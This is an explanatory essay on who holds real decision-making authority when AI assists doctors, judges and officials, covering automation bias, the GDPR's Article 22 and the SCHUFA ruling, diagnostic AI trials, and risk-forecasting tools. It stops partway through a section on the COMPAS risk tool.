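# Who Makes the Final Decision When AI Assists Doctors, Pilots and Judges

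## What it means to make the final decision

Hospitals, airlines and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) and older kinds of automation for work that doctors, pilots and judges once did unaided. Software reads scans, estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, holds an aircraft on course and drafts legal documents. Law or professional custom still reserves some decisions for a person. A doctor orders the treatment, a captain is responsible for the flight, and a human being makes the final decision in a court case under a recital of the EU's AI Act. How much this authority matters depends on how the person uses it and which part of the work the machine has taken over.

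Doctors, pilots and judges all face four kinds of task. Diagnosis means working out what is or was true, such as whether a patient has a tumour or who signed a contract. Prognosis means estimating how likely a future event is, such as death within a year. Execution means pursuing a goal that someone has already chosen, such as holding an altitude. Final judgement means choosing what to do, given the facts, the forecast and the values at stake.

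### The steps of a decision

When a bank receives a loan application, a person or a program gathers the applicant's records, assesses them (which includes diagnosis and prognosis), and recommends granting or refusing the loan. A person or a program then decides whether to grant it (final judgement), pays the money or sends a refusal (execution), and reviews the matter if the applicant complains. A machine can do any of these steps while people do the others.

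The final decision is the last choice that can change the outcome before it takes effect. A loan officer makes the final decision if she can still refuse the loan when the file reaches her desk. The clerk who posts the letter does not make it if he has no power to hold the letter back. An ombudsman who hears the complaint six months later does not make it either, because by then the applicant has lost the house she wanted to buy.

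The person who decides last has less control than it seems, because earlier steps shape the choice. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, discusses this at length. Before a recommendation appears on the screen, the software has already selected which data count and drawn inferences from them. A loan officer, for example, chooses among options that automated steps have already framed.

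### Formal and effective authority

A person has formal authority over a decision if it is issued in their name and they answer for it. Effective authority belongs to whichever person or system has the view that determines the outcome. A doctor working alone has both, but when a machine makes recommendations, she may keep formal authority while the machine's output determines the outcome.

One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor they frequently followed the tool. Some scholars call this kind of arrangement "quasi-automation".

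The employer can have the same effect. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override its recommendations, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against welfare claims from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review. Staff in both countries had reasons to approve the output even if they didn't trust it, and retraining them to be more sceptical would have done little about those reasons.

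### Four ways to divide the work

Most combinations of person and machine fall under one of four arrangements. They differ in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises and a person chooses | Nothing takes effect | The person |
| The machine acts unless a person vetoes | The machine's output takes effect | The person, if she has a real chance to step in; otherwise the machine |
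| The machine acts and a person reviews afterwards | The output has already taken effect | The machine |
| The machine acts alone | The output takes effect and stands | The machine |

The Durham tool is an example of advice. How well a veto works depends on how closely the person holding it is paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver aboard to take over if necessary. She was watching a television show on her phone when the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

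Online platforms commonly use software to remove posts and have people review the removals afterwards. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto point out in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the EU's Digital Services Act requires qualified staff at the complaint stage, which implies that platforms may automate everything before it. That may be tolerable for a deleted post, but it is less so for an arrest. The EDPS notes that when a system picks out suspects and officers later release some of them, the human check comes after the harm. The standard example of a machine acting alone is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

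An autonomous system here means one whose output takes effect without a person approving that particular output. By this definition, the last three arrangements all involve autonomous systems, including the one with a veto.

### Two hundred signatures a day

Suppose an official in a benefits office receives 200 recommendations a day from a machine. She spends two minutes on each, changes one and signs the rest unchanged. Her name is on every letter, so she has formal authority in all 200 cases. She also makes the final decision in all of them, since nothing goes out until she signs. It is harder to tell whether she has effective authority, and her override rate of 0.5 per cent is not enough to show it either way.

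Suppose an official reviews 200 letters produced by a machine in a day and changes one. She may have corrected the machine's only error, but if it made ten, she let at least nine wrong letters through. The daily record would be the same in both cases. In Spain, external auditors found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement was.

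Better evidence comes from looking at how she works. Two minutes may be enough to check that a form is signed but far too little to weigh a disputed medical history, so an auditor would want to know which documents she opens and for how long. The auditor would also want to read the one file she changed, since correcting a postcode doesn't show judgement. The work needed to override a recommendation also matters. If she must write a page of reasons each time she disagrees but none when she agrees, the office's procedure favours agreement before she makes her choice.

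An auditor can also test the official directly. She could record her own view before seeing the recommendation, as some radiologists do with AI readings of scans, and the auditor could count how often she then switches to the machine's answer. Or the office could plant files with deliberately wrong recommendations. Security screeners are already tested in a similar way. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model, inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners whether they caught them. If the official corrects 36 of 40 planted files, her low override rate reflects a good machine. If she corrects only two, she is just signing off on the machine's decisions.

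Planted errors can be used only where an independent check shows whether an answer was right, as a biopsy does for a suspected tumour. Many official decisions have no such check, but an experiment can still show whose view prevails. Researchers can give a group of officials a set of closed files, attach a recommendation to grant to a random half of the files and a recommendation to refuse to the rest, and compare the results. If officials grant 90 per cent of the first half and 15 per cent of the second, the recommendation alone moves the outcome by 75 percentage points. A gap of 100 points would mean that the machine has all the effective authority, and a gap of zero that it has none. The gap does not show whether the machine's influence is justified, and whether human review makes outcomes more accurate is a separate empirical question.

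### Two hard cases

An automated external defibrillator treats cardiac arrest and is often kept on the wall in places such as railway stations and gyms. Its software analyses the heart rhythm through pads on the patient's chest. In the common semi-automatic type, if the software detects a rhythm that a shock can treat, the device charges and a recorded voice tells the bystander to press a button.

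By the definition above, the bystander makes the final decision to give the shock. She can hold back, and she should if somebody is touching the patient. But she knows nothing about the heart rhythm, so in effect the device alone determines whether it is treatable. When the software finds no treatable rhythm, the machine also makes the final decision, because the button does nothing and the bystander cannot deliver a shock even if she is certain the software is wrong. Fully automatic models replace the button with a spoken warning and then deliver the shock themselves, which removes the person's final decision but changes almost nothing about how the rhythm is judged. The definition identifies who has the last point of control, but that person may contribute very little judgement.

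The other hard case is an automated ruling that the losing party can appeal to a human judge. Who makes the final decision depends on when the ruling takes effect. If the law suspends it until the appeal is over, the judge makes the final decision in every case that reaches her. If it takes effect immediately, so that a tenant has to leave his flat at once, for example, the machine has made the final decision, and the appeal can only produce a second decision about what happens next.

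Even with suspension, the machine makes the final decision in cases that nobody appeals. If the losing parties contest 50 rulings out of 1,000, the other 950 stand as the machine made them. Letting the deadline pass settles only whether a judge will look at the case, even if one could call it the losing party's last choice. A person may also let it pass because he has no money or no lawyer. A judge who hears an appeal has the machine's ruling in front of her, so everything said about the official with 200 files applies to her as well.

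### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

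People can therefore be involved at two different points, which *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) distinguishes. If a person meaningfully reviews the case before the decision is made, the GDPR's prohibition does not apply. Review on request afterwards is a safeguard, and the decision still counts as automated under the GDPR even though it can be appealed to a person.

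Because of the word "solely", an obvious way round the prohibition is to put somebody else at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such a chain in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay loans and supplies them to banks and other businesses. A lender had turned down a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company for her data and for the deletion of entries she thought wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which was 85.96 per cent according to Nathan Genicot in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual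 decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. On the effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The Court held that where a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is itself the decision.

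The court also had a practical reason. If only the bank counted as making the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have to give her one because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In the terms used above, SCHUFA argued that it lacked formal authority, but the Court looked at effective authority. Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person does not invoke it, but a credit score remains lawful if an exception applies and the safeguards are in place. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts about whether German law supplied a valid exception, because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

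Genicot welcomes the result, but notes that the same score counts as a decision if one bank refuses everyone below a threshold, and only as information if another bank weighs it with other factors. The agency must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it cannot know how buyers will use the score. He suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision, and points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which agencies must disclose scores however they are later used. This rule would be easier to apply, but it would classify some scores as decisions even though no lender followed them.

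The Court's reasoning bears on the official with 200 files. If her signature follows the recommendation in almost all cases, calling the machine's output preparatory work looks as weak as SCHUFA's argument did. This is an extrapolation, though, because the case involved two separate companies, and the Court relied partly on the gap in protection that splitting the process between them would have created.

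### When human involvement counts

Under the 2017 joint guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, which Levitina summarises, the official's involvement counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers other sources of information besides the machine's output. If staff apply an automated profile to people but have no real influence on the result, the decision is still automated. The AI Act also requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems have the necessary competence, training and authority.

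Levitina thinks these rules are inadequate because they require a human reviewer but set few standards for how well the reviewer must do the work. The person affected has no influence over that either. Inadequate review can also go undetected. An organisation that claims human involvement can conclude that Article 22 does not apply and that it therefore need not tell people about the automation. People who never learn that a machine scored them cannot complain that the human review was a formality.

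The EDPS examines working conditions in more detail, in a paper that expressly offers no legal interpretation. It adopts four conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The system must give the operator a means to intervene and override it, and she must have the information she needs to judge its output. She must be free in practice to depart from that output, which the Polish advisers were not. Her intentions must also fit the role, a condition that the Robodebt staff, who worked to volume targets, did not meet. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is automated and build its safeguards accordingly. The burden belongs with the organisation because it sets the caseload and holds the records that would show who decides. Schwemer and Koivisto would first ask at what point in a process a human is necessary and why,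 a question they think is mostly missing from EU law.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a company could then treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even where a person could make the same decision, and that human intervention might become a formality. The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, partly reversed the proposed changes. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the article's structure. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April explanatory note on the second draft, confirms that the prohibition with limited exemptions stays. But a recital in that draft keeps the looser reading of "necessary", under which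 automation need not be the only way to make the decision.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until the Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late November, as the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reported in its bulletin *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Until the two agree, Article 22 remains law in the form the Court interpreted in 2023.

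## Diagnosis: establishing what is the case

A diagnosis is a claim about the present or the past, so it is already true or false when it is made. Often a biopsy or some other independent check can establish which, providing what researchers call the ground truth. This makes diagnosis the easiest of the four tasks to hand over to a machine. A hospital can run a program on thousands of stored scans whose answers it already knows and count the mistakes without putting a patient at risk. To test a forecast, it would have to wait for the outcome, which treatment might change in the meantime. Execution must eventually be tested on a real aircraft or a living patient, where an error does harm at once. Final judgement depends partly on values, and no laboratory test can establish whether a patient is right to prefer two good years to five bad ones.

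### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

A test can miss an illness or raise a false alarm, and a single figure for "accuracy" doesn't distinguish these errors. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. A patient who has just received a result needs to know how often such results are right. That share is called the positive predictive value for alarms and the negative predictive value for all-clears.

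Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1 per cent of them have, using a test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent.

| | Alarm | All-clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are correct, or about 8 per cent, because the test wrongly flags one healthy person in ten and there are 99 healthy people for every ill one. The all-clears are correct 99.9 per cent of the time, although ten ill people receive one.

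A test's predictive value depends on how common the disease is among the people who take it. If 20 per cent of them had the disease, the same test would give 1,800 true alarms and 800 false ones, so 69 per cent of its alarms would be right. Moving the threshold for an alarm trades missed cases against false alarms, and choosing the threshold involves values as well as facts. An 8 per cent predictive value may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a second examination, but it would be indefensible if an alarm led straight to surgery.

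### Diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients have eye examinations as often as recommended. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for the disease in photographs taken at a family doctor's practice. No doctor has to read the images. IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

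*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. According to the FDA's decision summary, available on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, the camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. After the software had given its result, a professional photographer took more detailed images with different equipment. Three expert graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin then classified these images by majority vote, without knowing the software's result.

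The researchers could analyse 819 participants. The graders found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and the software flagged 173 of these and missed 25. It cleared 556 of the other 621 participants and wrongly flagged 65. The published sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and specificity of 90.7 per cent differ slightly from the raw counts because the researchers adjusted for a recruitment drive aimed at patients with high blood sugar. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent the researchers had set in advance.

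In the raw counts, 73 per cent of the alarms were right. Of the 500 participants who joined outside the recruitment drive, 97 had the disease. At that rate, about 69 per cent of alarms would be right, based on the published figures. That is far better than 8 per cent, mostly because retinopathy is common among people with diabetes.

The trial has weaknesses. The maker's staff were among the authors, and 40 participants had no usable grading. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent, below the target. The trial treated a vote among human graders as the correct diagnosis, so the figures measure agreement with careful experts who had better pictures. Still, that grading standard is demanding. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients directly found between 33 and 73 per cent of the cases it identified. The software also flagged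 all 16 participants with the most advanced form of the disease.

When the images are good enough, the program tells the doctor either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to screen again in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. A specialist examines patients with a positive result and discusses treatment with them, but patients with a negative result may not see a specialist for a year. The FDA tells physicians in its summary to review the results and advise their patients, so the family doctor keeps formal authority over the referral. But if she cannot read a retinal photograph herself, she has little basis for overriding a negative result, and the software has most of the effective authority.

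The FDA still permits this arrangement and classifies the device as prescription-only and middle-risk. The federal rule, in the eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices* subpart, requires makers to test sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values. The label must warn that the device gives "a screening diagnosis only" and that follow-up care is critical. IDx-DR is now sold as LumineticsCore, and the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page, in a copy from May 2026, lists three makers of such devices. One of them, AEYE Health, has since reported three trials totalling more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026). The maker of IDx-DR also accepts contractual liability in place of the clinician, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls exceptional.

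The authorisation covers one disease. In the trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. It was working as designed, since it was not built to look for glaucoma, but an ophthalmologist examining the same eyes might have noticed the sign.

### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

Reading a chest X-ray is a broader task, because the image can show dozens of diseases. Oxipit's program ChestLink issues final reports only on X-rays that it classes as normal with high confidence. It does so "without any involvement from a human doctor", according to the company's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* Radiologists read all the others.

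A Danish group led by Louis Plesner tested ChestLink on 1,529 X-rays from hospital patients. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* reported that the program could take up to 28 per cent of the normal X-rays off radiologists' lists, and Plesner said that his group had not found a single major mistake. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChestLink sent 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays to a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1 per cent, and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones. It therefore gave 130 all-clears, less than a tenth of the total, and ten of them, or one in 13, were wrong. Most of these X-rays were abnormal, and the same program would have a higher negative predictive value (the share of all-clears that are correct) in a healthier population.

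Vasilev and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of such programs and found a pooled sensitivity of 97.8 per cent. The share of X-rays that the programs sorted by themselves ranged from 15 to 99.8 per cent. At the top of that range, in an Indian study, the program missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. The reviewers conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice, which is more than their evidence supports. Only two of the 11 studies tested programs on X-rays as they came in. The reviewers themselves conducted one of those two, a Russian study of 575,549 X-rays with almost perfect results.

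ChestLink holds a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements for sale, and the mark covers autonomous use. British hospitals cannot use it autonomously because, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, the UK's rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the report. They would like a route to changing those rules, but point out that radiologists have not agreed on what "normal" means. An X-ray that is unremarkable for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease could be alarming in a healthy 20-year-old. And a lifelong smoker who is coughing and losing weight may need a CT scan even if his X-ray is normal, because he could still have cancer.

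Software can also classify magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions. Ground truth is better here, because a pathologist can examine a lesion once a doctor has removed it. But doctors rarely remove lesions that look harmless, so a melanoma that the software wrongly clears may go unnoticed until it grows. DERM, a system from the British company Skin Analytics, has a CE mark for autonomous use. It can clear a lesion without a dermatologist, while suspicious lesions go to a specialist. The radiation rules do not apply, because a photograph involves no X-rays. NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on new treatments and devices, has recommended DERM for use while hospitals collect more evidence. In the United States, the FDA has authorised a handheld device called DermaSensor, but only to help doctors decide whether to refer a patient, and the doctor must still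 assess the lesion.

### Breast screening and the MASAI trial

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

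The researchers identified cancers that screening had missed by waiting for them to come to light. Those found between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round, are called interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and narrowly did so. The results are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, so the trial did not establish the 12 per cent cut in AusDoc's headline.

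Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, with AI, screening found 29 per cent more cancers and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble, which is a worry with any screening that finds more. But sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and this somewhat weakens the worry.

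In both groups, radiologists decided whether to recall a woman for further tests. At least one radiologist looked at each mammogram, so MASAI cannot show what would happen if the software cleared women by itself. The results also do not show how much the scores influenced the radiologists, which trials of doctors working with AI would need to test.

### What makes a diagnosis safe to delegate

The retinopathy program has the clearest permission to work without a doctor, and it also answers the narrowest question. Its makers could say in advance what counted as the disease, how severe it had to be and which camera the clinic would use. "Is this chest X-ray normal?" is a looser question, and people have to agree on what "normal" means before it can be answered reliably.

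It must also be possible to check the answer, both before the device goes on sale and afterwards. The check can be slow, as in MASAI, or rely on a vote among experts, as in the retinopathy trial. Either kind lets a regulator estimate the product's error rate and refuse the product if the rate is too high. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists keep rereading a random sample of the X-rays the software has cleared, because accuracy can drift when the patients or the equipment change.

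In all three delegated cases, a doctor reviews the positive results. A false alarm means a worrying week and an appointment for the patient, but the specialist can correct it before anyone operates. Nobody routinely corrects a missed case, so the ten ill people given an all-clear in the example have to rely on the next screening round or their own symptoms. Delegation therefore gives the machine the most power over the people it classifies as healthy, and it is easiest to defend where the disease progresses slowly and the patient will come back.

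### Whether a court's fact-finding is diagnosis

Before a court can decide what to do, it usually has to establish what happened, such as whether a tenant paid the rent in March or who was driving a car. These are diagnostic questions as defined here, and the comparison with medicine is fair up to a point. Like a doctor, a judge uses incomplete evidence to infer something she did not observe. She can convict an innocent person, which corresponds to a false alarm, or acquit a guilty one, which corresponds to a missed case. Courts already rely on machines for some narrow findings, such as the amount of alcohol in a driver's breath, where a technician can check the device against a sample of known strength.

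Most disputed facts have no such sample. DNA tests have cleared some convicted prisoners years later, but only where biological traces survived and bore on guilt. Appeal courts typically review how the trial judge reached her findings, and they have no independent record of the event to compare them with. As a result, nobody knows the sensitivity or specificity of a criminal trial, or what share of defendants are guilty. Without that share, nobody could calculate the predictive value of a program's guilty findings, even if they knew its error rates.

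Evidence in court also comes from people who want to win. Witnesses can lie, and lawyers can prepare them. Litigants can therefore adapt their evidence to a program, whereas a tumour looks the same whatever software the hospital uses. If litigants learned that a program tended to rate statements containing exact times as credible, they would start supplying exact times, and the error rates measured in earlier tests would no longer apply.

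A court's findings also depend on the standard of proof. In England and the United States, a criminal court must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court generally decides only what is more likely than not. The same evidence can therefore be enough to award damages but not to convict. The criminal standard is higher because punishing an innocent person is considered worse than letting a guilty one go, so the finding already involves a value judgement.

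A court also cannot decline to answer. IDx-DR, by contrast, returned "insufficient quality" for 33 of the 852 participants whose images the experts had graded, and such patients can retake the test or see a specialist. If the evidence about the March rent is evenly balanced, the judge must still rule, and the party with the burden of proof loses. Her ruling does not mean that events happened as the other side said. Likewise, an acquittal means that the prosecution did not prove its case, and the defendant may or may not have committed the crime. Fact-finding in court thus includes both diagnosis and rules for what to do when the diagnosis fails.

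### Paar's argument and a reply

Elisabeth Paar, a legal scholar at the University of Graz, argued in 2026 that machines cannot find facts as judges do and that more data or computing power is unlikely to change this. She divides fact-finding into taking evidence and assessing it. A judge who hears a witness has to follow the answers, notice any contradiction with the case file and think of the next question. The judge then has to decide whom to believe, which takes knowledge of how people behave and how the physical world works.

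Paar accepts that language software can do the organisational part of this work, such as searching thousands of documents in a large case and pointing out possible inconsistencies. She objects to using it for evaluation because, she argues, language models learn statistical patterns in text and have no grasp of the world that the text describes. They can produce a sensible question for a witness without understanding the reply, and they tend to treat an unusual case like the average one in their training data. During a hearing, what the judge needs to ask also depends on which legal rule might apply, and an unexpected answer may bring a different rule into play. Nobody can therefore fix the question in advance the way the makers of IDx-DR did.

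Paar makes her strongest claim about nonverbal signals. Software can record a witness's face, voice and gestures and assign them to categories such as fear or anger. But no independent check shows what the witness felt, and his own account is unreliable when he has a case to win. Paar adds that a judge can interpret such signals because she has felt fear and shame herself, as the witness has, while a machine that has never felt them can only classify the signals.

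Paar concedes that human judges are poor at reading other people's emotions, and the best reply starts there. If no ground truth exists for what a witness feels, the judge's reading is as unverified as the machine's. Shared experience may even mislead her, since an honest witness and a liar can look alike when both are frightened. A litigant who says he paid the rent wants the court to decide correctly whether he did. If a program reached the correct answer more often than judges did, it would be hard to justify to him rejecting its findings because it had never felt fear.

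Given this reply, anyone who objects that language models lack understanding also has to show that this leads to wrong findings, and in what kinds of case. Linguists and philosophers dispute whether the models understand anything, as Paar acknowledges, but researchers can test her claims about how well they perform particular tasks, such as weighing expert reports and interpreting contracts. Results from older models may be weak evidence about newer ones. The claim that machines lack human experience will not go out of date in the same way, but it is not by itself evidence that their findings would be less accurate.

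The reply depends on comparing error rates, and courts have almost none to compare, so it does not show that machines are ready to find facts. Researchers could measure some error rates by staging events, such as a theft in an office with cameras running. Some witnesses would tell the truth and others would lie for a reward. Judges and programs would then question them separately, and the recording would provide the ground truth that real trials lack. Researchers could do this without settling what understanding is. But a staged theft carries no prison sentence, and no lawyer would have prepared the witnesses, so a program that did better than the judges would still need to be tested on people with a strong reason to deceive it.

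## Prognosis: forecasting what will happen

A prognosis is a forecast, such as how likely a patient is to survive the year or a defendant is to reoffend if released. Insurers, doctors and parole boards used statistical formulas to make such estimates long before anyone called the formulas AI. Most risk tools in criminal justice still seem to use such formulas rather than machine learning, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges.

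### How a forecast differs from a diagnosis

Unlike a diagnosis, a forecast concerns something that hasn't happened yet, and the outcome depends partly on what the doctor does next. A patient's chance of dying within a year might be 60 per cent without an operation and 25 per cent with one, so a single figure means little unless the doctor says whether it applies with or without the operation. Similarly, a defendant may be less likely to miss his trial if the court sends him a reminder.

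A single case cannot show whether a probability was right. If a doctor gives a patient a 30 per cent chance of dying and the patient dies, the doctor may still have been right. To check, one would have to follow perhaps 1,000 patients given the same figure and see whether about 300 died. Statisticians call a forecaster calibrated if her figures match the results in this way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of criminal risk tools report calibration.

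A program can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If 30 per cent of all defendants reoffend, for example, it could simply give every defendant a 30 per cent risk. Researchers therefore also measure how well a program ranks people. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the program gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools for decisions before trial, which found values between 0.64 and 0.73. These tools do better than chance, but they often put two defendants in the wrong order.

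Acting on a forecast can also hide the outcome. If a judge detains a defendant because she expects him to reoffend, nobody can find out whether he would have. She will hear about people she released who committed crimes, but never about people she detained who would have committed none, so she can learn from only one of her two kinds of mistake.

Treatment can also distort a program's predictions. In the 1990s, American researchers trained programs on hospital records to predict which patients would die of pneumonia, and one program rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Doctors had sent these patients straight to intensive care because they were so worried about them, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of its most vulnerable patients.

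A forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. Some patients remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest, and doctors may withdraw life support if they expect no meaningful recovery. Suppose a program predicts no meaningful recovery for 100 such patients, but 20 of them would have recovered with more time. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, all the patients die, and the program appears to have been right every time. A new program trained on these records would repeat the mistake.

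To measure the real error rate, researchers have to keep the forecast from the treating doctors, or study hospitals where doctors continue treating such patients. Under European guidelines, doctors should wait at least 72 hours and combine several kinds of test. This reduces but does not remove the danger, because a doctor who withdraws treatment on the fourth day still cannot know how the patient would have been doing on the tenth.

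### The threshold rule

Even a well-calibrated forecast leaves open how high a risk must be before someone acts on it. Suppose a judge must decide whether to detain a defendant before his trial. If he would otherwise commit a crime, detaining him brings a benefit, B. If he would not, detaining him has a cost, C, which includes his lost liberty and perhaps his job. Let p be the probability that he will offend if she releases him. The expected benefit of detention is p × B, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Detention is worthwhile if

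p × B > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C).

The threshold depends only on how B compares with C.

| The judge's valuation | Threshold | Defendant with a 30 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| B is four times C | 20 per cent | Detain |
| B equals C | 50 per cent | Release |
| C is four times B | 80 per cent | Release |

Suppose 100 defendants each have a 30 per cent risk of offending. Detaining them all stops 30 people who would have offended and needlessly locks up the other 70. If preventing a crime matters four times as much as avoiding a needless detention, the benefit is 120 units and the harm is 70. If the two matter equally, the benefit is 30 and the harm is 70.

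Two judges can therefore accept the same forecast for the same defendant and reach opposite decisions without either making a factual mistake. Better software wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they would still disagree if they knew that exactly 30 of the 100 would offend. How they weigh the possible errors stops mattering only as the probability approaches zero or 100 per cent, which forecasts of human behaviour rarely do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also treat the choice of threshold as a value judgement, and suggest that some of the difference between lenient and strict judges reflects which error they would rather make.

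The rule is simpler than real decisions. B is much larger for a shooting than for a missed court date, so a single threshold for all offences makes little sense. B should also count only the harm that detention prevents, which may be small if the defendant commits the same crime a month after his release. A high risk of a bad outcome doesn't mean that the proposed action will help. In medicine, for example, a patient who will almost certainly die within a year may gain nothing from a hip replacement.

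Some programs report only a label such as "high risk", so somebody has chosen the cut-off before anyone sees the result. A judge who detains everyone with that label adopts a view about B and C that she may never have considered.

### What a COMPAS score predicts

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the best-known risk tool in American criminal justice. Northpointe, now called Equivant, designed it to help corrections departments decide how to supervise and treat offenders, and courts later began using it too. It uses the person's criminal file and an interview to produce separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new offence and of a violent offence.

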